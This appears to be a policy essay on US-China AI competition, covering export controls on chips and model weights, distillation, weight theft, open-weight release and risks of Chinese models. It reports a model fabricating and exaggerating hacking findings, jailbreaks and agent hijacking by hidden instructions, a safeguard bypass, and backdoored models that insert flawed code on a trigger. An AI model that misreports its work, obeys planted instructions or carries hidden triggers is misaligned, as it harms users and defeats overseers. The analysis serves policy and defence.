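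China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes a US policy that began as a general effort to prevent AI misuse and became an effort to slow China. A Chinese official who reads the policy this way could reasonably suspect that a proposed slowdown is another way to keep China behind.

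The objection is serious, but some cooperation has happened with the controls in place. In September 2026 the two governments moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. The Cold War offers a stronger precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western allies were restricting computer exports to the Soviet bloc. But those agreements limited both sides. China has less reason to accept an agreement that slows its developers while the chip controls remain and the Americans keep their lead.

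The two governments can hold talks before they trust each other. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged them to use their September dialogue to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the pace of its development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Most of the security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey also wanted Washington to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Such talks require little from either side, but they can't replace the chip controls unless each side can check what the other is doing.

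### What verification would require

An agreement to slow AI would need checks on how many chips each side has, where they are and how they are being used. Large sites are the easiest to find. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, so inspectors could detect it from its power supply and satellite images. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would need about three megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than a limit on all frontier research.

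A fixed limit on compute would also loosen every year. If better methods cut the cost of a given ability fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, then after two years a developer could do with one chip what once took 16. The limit would have to fall to hold abilities steady, and the two governments would have to agree on how fast.

China's existing stock of chips would be hard to count. Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is more than a million H100-equivalents wide, so inspectors might not notice if China left that many off its declaration. China would also have to admit to smuggling the chips to declare them, so an agreement might need an amnesty. Location checks could help with American chips that have them, but not with Huawei's unless China added something similar, so monitoring will get harder as China makes more of its own chips. This is a security argument for selling China some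 chips that inspectors could track.

Counting chips doesn't show whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to run agents that design the next model. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-level access to check this, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But an American bank supervisor works for the bank's own government, while an agreement with China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted to work inside DeepSeek and Anthropic. Anyone with that much access could also learn enough to help a competitor.

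## Controls on access to AI models

Chip controls limit what a rival can build and run for itself, but they don't stop a Chinese company or spy agency from using, imitating or stealing an American model. Governments have therefore begun to control models too, though with less experience and weaker legal tools than they have for hardware.

### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

A model's weights are a computer file, so someone can send a copy abroad and keep the original, which a smuggler cannot do with an H100 chip bound for China. The 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so they fit on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in under 40 minutes.

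A rival may be able to imitate a closed model without obtaining its weights. Anyone with an account can question the model from another country, often through an intermediary that hides their location, and then train their own model on the answers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can get them back.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented reason to control who uses a model is the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's own coding agent did most of the tactical work. The hackers wrote software to direct the agent and got it to comply by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model surveyed networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted stolen data and documented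 its progress. People intervened at only a few decision points. A shortage of skilled labour has always limited how many organisations a hacking unit can attack at once, and the model supplied much of that labour.

But the group broke into only a few of its targets, using mostly ordinary, freely available tools. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the account comes from a single company describing the misuse of its own product. The account leaves open whether the hackers could have done the same things without AI, only more slowly. A ban on foreign users might not have stopped them, since they lied to the model about their purpose and would presumably have lied about their nationality too. The model's mistakes are less reassuring now than they were in 2025, because models have become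 much more reliable.

### Licences for exporting weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export category for model weights, numbered 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about a month to reach that threshold. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the category in November 2026. BIS had never enforced the rule, so nobody can say from experience how well the control would have worked.

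An export control on model weights would probably have affected few people outside the AI companies, because customers who use a model over a network never receive its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that weights fit export law well because they are an item that someone can transfer. The people most affected would be developers' foreign staff, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70%. That share includes citizens and permanent residents, who would be exempt, so fewer people would need a licence.

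The category also excluded published weights, so a company that needed a licence to send its model to a data centre in Brazil could have published the same model online without one.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that look for software flaws to fix. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

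The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had found several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could write the same code.

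If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, but they gave no details in their letter. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain a ban on foreigners much better than the technique does, since Americans could use the technique too, but the report rests on a single source.

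On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

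The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model as controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over a network as an export, which contradicted what BIS had told companies since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls ended after 18 days, which probably left a court little to decide.

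Anthropic and the government both concluded that they should settle such questions before a model is released. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

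An executive order of 2 June had already set up a scheme under which developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Holding back a new model does much less damage than recalling one, because no hospital or bank has built anything on it yet. But the scheme is voluntary, and CFR argues that without a proper law the government will keep improvising with export controls.

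### Countries that depend on American models

Allied governments and companies lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, promising access without borders, and they interpret the timing as a response. Z.ai must have begun developing the model before the order, but it may have chosen the release date and slogan in response.

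They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June, and large companies often buy directly from developers, so the figure is little evidence of the order's effect. CEPA and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* both expect foreign customers to look for other suppliers. That is plausible, but neither measures how many have done so.

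Woodward and Rogoyski give the fullest account of what such "dependent states" can do. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Most countries therefore can't train a competitive model of their own, but they can afford to run models that others have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

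They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep the weights of an open model in their own country with enough hardware to run it. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to these alternatives and asking the US government for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Even a downloaded model needs machines to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3.

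Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent for Washington. Despite decades of alliance, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June order may prove an exception, but they expect a government that has used such a power once to use it again. The 18-day interruption gives allies reason mainly to keep a backup, though a year-long one would have given them a much stronger reason to pay for alternatives.

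### Measures against distillation

Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when companies use it appropriately but objects to large-scale secret copying. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives later figures from Anthropic, all of them minimums. Daily averages make the different periods easier to compare.

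| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI has made similar accusations, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). In February it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, and in September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale.

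The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. None of these steps penalised the Chinese companies.

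China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

The developers' own defences may matter more. In October Anthropic said that early results showed its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, while wrongly blocking fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. Indirect collection is harder to stop. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to companies that buy other people's conversations with American models. Closing fake accounts doesn't stop this trade, because the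 conversations come from genuine customers.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The volume of data looks small. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be about 150 billion, or 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But volume is a poor guide to distillation's effect, because training on a strong model's worked solutions can improve another model more than training on the same amount of ordinary web text.

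Distillation can't fully replace chips. A company still needs them to train a large base model before tuning it, and then to serve its users. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that distillation cuts some costs without ending the shortage of compute. But Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of outputs from American models and warns that this could undercut the chip controls.

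If distillation explains much of China's progress, the new safeguards should make Chinese models released in 2027 fall further behind. This is only a rough test, because the US government tightened the chip rules at almost the same time, which could also widen the gap.

### Theft of weights

Stolen weights are worth more than distilled answers, because the thief gets all of the model's abilities and can remove its safeguards.

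The usual framework for securing model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes five levels of security. A company at the first level can stop amateurs. Higher levels protect against professional criminals and disloyal employees, then against routine operations by the most capable states. The fifth is meant to withstand an operation that such a state treats as a top priority. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

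The law still doesn't require any of these levels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but lets them set the standard. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings and machines that house them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A company could comply with either law and still have weights that a determined intelligence service could easily steal.

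No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the owner of a copied file still has the file and may never notice the theft. The known cases are of other kinds. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had got into an earlier version of Mythos, which would have let them use the model without giving them a copy.

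Because the file is so large, a company can slow its theft by limiting how fast data leaves its most sensitive computers. At 10 megabits a second, 2.8 terabytes would take about 26 days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice. Tighter security slows researchers down and costs money, but it doesn't cut off any customer or anger any ally. It is therefore among the least controversial tools, and a government that worries about Chinese access could reasonably start with it.

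### Should governments restrict open-weight release?

Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless if the developer publishes them. People who want to restrict publication argue mainly that nobody can undo it. Anthropic could close the accounts of the hackers it caught in 2025, but Moonshot can't take its open model Kimi K3 away from anyone who has downloaded it. The danger grows as open models get better at hacking.

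A coalition opposed to these controls, which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM, argued on 24 July 2026 that defenders can't detect or simulate AI-aided attacks without models as capable as the attackers'. It also warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The June directive supports the second argument, because companies that relied on Fable 5 for security work lost access overnight, while attackers could keep using downloaded models.

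The evidence that AI helps defenders is good, but much of it involves closed models. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent, which uses Google's own model, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Attackers already knew about the flaw, but Big Sleep found it in time for SQLite's developers to fix it. That success is a reason to give defenders strong models, but a developer can do so without publishing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Small organisations and foreign governments are most likely to be left out of such an arrangement, and an open model may be their only dependable choice.

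Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. Woodward and Rogoyski say that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

The best argument against banning American companies from publishing model weights is that strong Chinese models are already available. Under a ban, attackers could still download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and more developers would build on Chinese models. Similarly, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

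This argument doesn't apply to a model well ahead of anything already available. Publishing one of the best closed models would immediately give away its lead of several months. A limit that applied only above the level of existing open models would preserve that delay and do little harm to American developers. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. A few months are enough to fix many flaws in browsers and operating systems, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. Defenders against biological weapons often have no comparable flaw to fix.

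Some would regulate the companies that run open models for others. The Little Tech Association, in a letter for 179 founders and companies, said that most people will use the largest open models through specialised hosting providers, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. Such checks could catch a criminal who has to rent 64 processors but wouldn't affect the Chinese army, which has its own.

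Woodward and Rogoyski mention that China could restrict publication of its companies' future models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. An American limit on the most dangerous releases would then protect much more than it can now, so Washington has a reason to raise the subject in its talks with Beijing before acting alone.

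## Restrictions on foreign AI models and on investment

Governments also try to keep out a rival's AI products and investment. At first they mostly banned Chinese apps from officials' phones. Keeping Chinese AI out has become harder because American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models, which they can use without dealing with a Chinese supplier.

### Four dangers of using a foreign model

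People who warn against Chinese models worry about several dangers. Chinese authorities can order DeepSeek to hand over what users type into its app, such as the text of a contract. A model could have hidden behaviour, such as writing flawed code only when a prompt mentions a particular customer. It could have weak security, so that outsiders can easily trick it. Its answers could also favour the Chinese government. Running the model on one's own machines removes only the first danger.

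| Danger | Developer's own app | Downloaded weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to a foreign server | Yes | No, unless other software sends it there |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays the same, so testers can examine it |
| Weak security | Possible | Possible, though the user can add filters |
| Political slant | Possible, from the model or from filters on the service | Possible, if training put it in the weights |

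Many companies rent an open model from an American cloud provider instead. Their data then goes to that provider, but the other three dangers remain.

### Tests of security

In September 2025 CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests involved agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

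The centre also tested jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking is the greater concern for a company choosing a model, because the company is the victim, whereas jailbreaking mostly endangers other people.

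Newer Chinese models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of downloaded weights run on the centre's own servers. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.

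Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The GLM-5.2 results support his argument less strongly, which is some reason to trust the centre's testing. They also suggest that a buyer should test each model instead of judging its security by its country of origin.

### Tests of political slant

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations per model. When questioned in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared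 with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom Beijing imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general technical weakness can't explain most of it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals. They also chose many of the questions because Beijing censors their subjects, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

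A model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found in late 2025 that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Pan and Xu found that language made less difference than a model's origin, but three of their four Chinese models dated from 2023.

A selective answer is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found official Chinese messaging in all of them. Their study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often users would meet such messaging. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek answered a question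 about the Bucha atrocities in Ukraine vaguely and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". But the slant is not uniform. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), a researcher got DeepSeek's R1 to call Xi a dictator without any advanced tricks.

At least some of the slant is in the weights. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a review from a Central European think tank, researchers who ran R1 on their own machines still found censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the censorship also passes to models distilled from R1. But the American company CTGT found that the censorship disappeared when it distilled a newer DeepSeek model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research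 shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the original denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship disappeared. It designed the distilled model for financial work, so the training material may have contained little about politics.

How much a model's slant matters depends on its use. It hardly matters when a model sorts refund requests, but it could mislead people who use a model to summarise the news or teach history.

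### Evidence of hidden behaviour

Developers can build hidden behaviour into a model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

The closest thing to a real case comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found, according to CEIAS, that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended the increase, and it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects.

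Officials also fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing users' data, but Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. This is only partly reassuring, because a tester who doesn't know what triggers a backdoor could ask thousands of questions without activating it. A bank could reasonably avoid Chinese models for its most sensitive code and still use one to answer routine questions.

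### The House report of November 2026

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, the chair of the select committee on China, published a joint report on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They conclude that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

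Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the report. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

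The chairs compare this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Their evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. DoorDash told them that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The comparison is stronger on tracing, because a company can modify and rename a model and build it into other products, and a customer may never learn where it came from.

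The report also warns that attackers can use Chinese models. According to the report, Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 in computing. This is a serious danger, but barring American companies from using the model would not reduce it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs make 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing the models systematically, and building up American open-weight alternatives.

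### From device bans to wider bans

Banning foreign AI apps from government devices is the simplest tool and works best against risks to data. Officials can usually do their jobs without DeepSeek's app, and a ministry can block it within days. The ban does not affect a contractor that uses a Chinese model inside another product.

Procurement rules are meant to cover contractors. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and restricted their use in defence contracts. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar all federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries, with a process for exceptions.

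These rules only work if suppliers know what is in their software. A contractor that wrote code with Composer 2 might not have known that it was using a Chinese model. The House chairs therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

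The Commerce Department has broader powers over information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try the same against Chinese models, but a free model file that thousands of companies already have is much harder to block. Kaspersky had paying customers and sent them regular updates, which officials could cut off.

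ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department also examined adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. But listing may not block access, because the list mainly restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and Americans could still download the model.

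By autumn 2026 the US government had decided against a general ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes it as an attempt to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure would help customers who care about a model's origin and would cost much less than a ban. But if companies had to name only the country, customers would not learn whether a model is secure or where their data goes.

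### What exclusion would cost

The main objection is cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that model costs had driven the gross margin of Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026, meaning that it spent $1.50 on providing its service for every dollar it earned. Harvey's margin turned positive after it built a model on Kimi K3. One company's accounts can't show what a ban would cost the whole economy, but they explain why a warning from Congress may have little effect.

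American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Bot Mutiny reports that the best of them came only tenth in a ranking the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Companies could also pay for closed American models, which are generally stronger. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If a good American model were available at a similar price, many companies would probably switch without a ban.

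The evidence supports strict rules for defence systems and power grids, where one hidden flaw could do great harm and the government can afford a more expensive model. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary businesses that run a tested model on their own machines. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved American providers, which deals with the danger to data. Moolenaar replied that other risks remain. The tests of slant and hijacking support him, but a company can measure both before choosing a model.

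### Choices in Europe and Asia

Most other governments have acted against DeepSeek's app but not against its model weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan barred government agencies from using its service. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration in July.

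The European Union has no general ban on Chinese models. Colville and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, Europeans could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing the model's origin. They cite an early 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, in which 87% were willing to use Chinese models. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk technology suppliers in critical sectors. These powers might eventually cover AI.

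Britain did not announce a general ban when other governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025. It has put more effort into testing models, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the United States. American models are also foreign to Britain and the EU, and Washington cut off access to two of them in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, which Europe could use as a backup. A European ban on those models would protect against Chinese influence but make Europe more dependent on Washington.

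### Investment in both directions

A foreign buyer of an AI company could get its model weights, customer data and staff together. In the United States, a Treasury-led committee reviews purchases that give a foreign buyer control of an American business, as well as some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. The president can block a deal. Britain requires buyers to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 that every member state must screen foreign investment in such technologies.

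Investment screening often protects knowledge more than ownership. The first deal that Britain blocked under its current law, in 2022, would have licensed the University of Manchester's image-sensing technology to a Chinese company without giving it a stake in the university.

The United States also limits outbound investment. Since January 2025 Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or mass surveillance use, or models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving models above 10^23. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations by the usual method of estimation, so training it would not by itself have barred Americans from investing in the company. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until about March 2027 to revise the rules.

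Chinese AI companies have sources of money besides American investors. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in only 17% of funding deals for Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. CAISI reports that the company was worth $65 billion by mid-July, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. The Treasury rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so some of the buyers could be American. The House chairs add that Chinese state funds help developers carry heavy losses.

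Money still matters, because Chinese companies spend far less on AI than their American rivals. But blocking American investors reduces that spending only if nobody else replaces them. The Treasury's case for the rules relies more on what investors bring besides money, such as management advice and contacts with talented staff. That argument is most plausible when an experienced American investor backs a young company, and much less plausible when someone buys a few Z.ai shares in Hong Kong. No study has separated the effect of such help from the effect of the money.

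## What AI has added to foreign influence operations

Foreign governments can try to sway a country's voters without selling it an AI product or buying one of its companies. About half of the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey placed automated disinformation among the three greatest AI threats to American security. For an influence operation to do serious harm, someone has to produce the material, people have to see it, it has to change what they believe or do, and enough of them have to change to affect something like an election result. AI has clearly made production cheaper. There is much less evidence on the later steps, and people often quote a figure for one step, such as a video's views, as if it proved that the next step had happened.

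### Producing the material

The best study of how AI affects propaganda production is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which examined DCWeekly, a news site with ties to Russia. It found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after its operators began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. The researchers also showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the newer ones about as persuasive as the older ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Some articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model, including one to keep "a cynical tone" about NATO and American politicians.

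AI companies' threat reports mostly describe influence operators using AI for routine office work. In early 2025 Google said that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, mainly for research, translation and drafting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Members of one group, who seem to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports and write code to automate logins. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in linking opposition to them with Beijing, but it also reported that the campaign seemed to get little genuine engagement.

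Operators often don't need AI to produce most of their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site and to hide signs that they were Russian.

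An Iranian operation used AI more ambitiously. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). ChatGPT also wrote the cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Russia did something similar in 2020 by hiring real freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, a step that AI let the Iranians skip.

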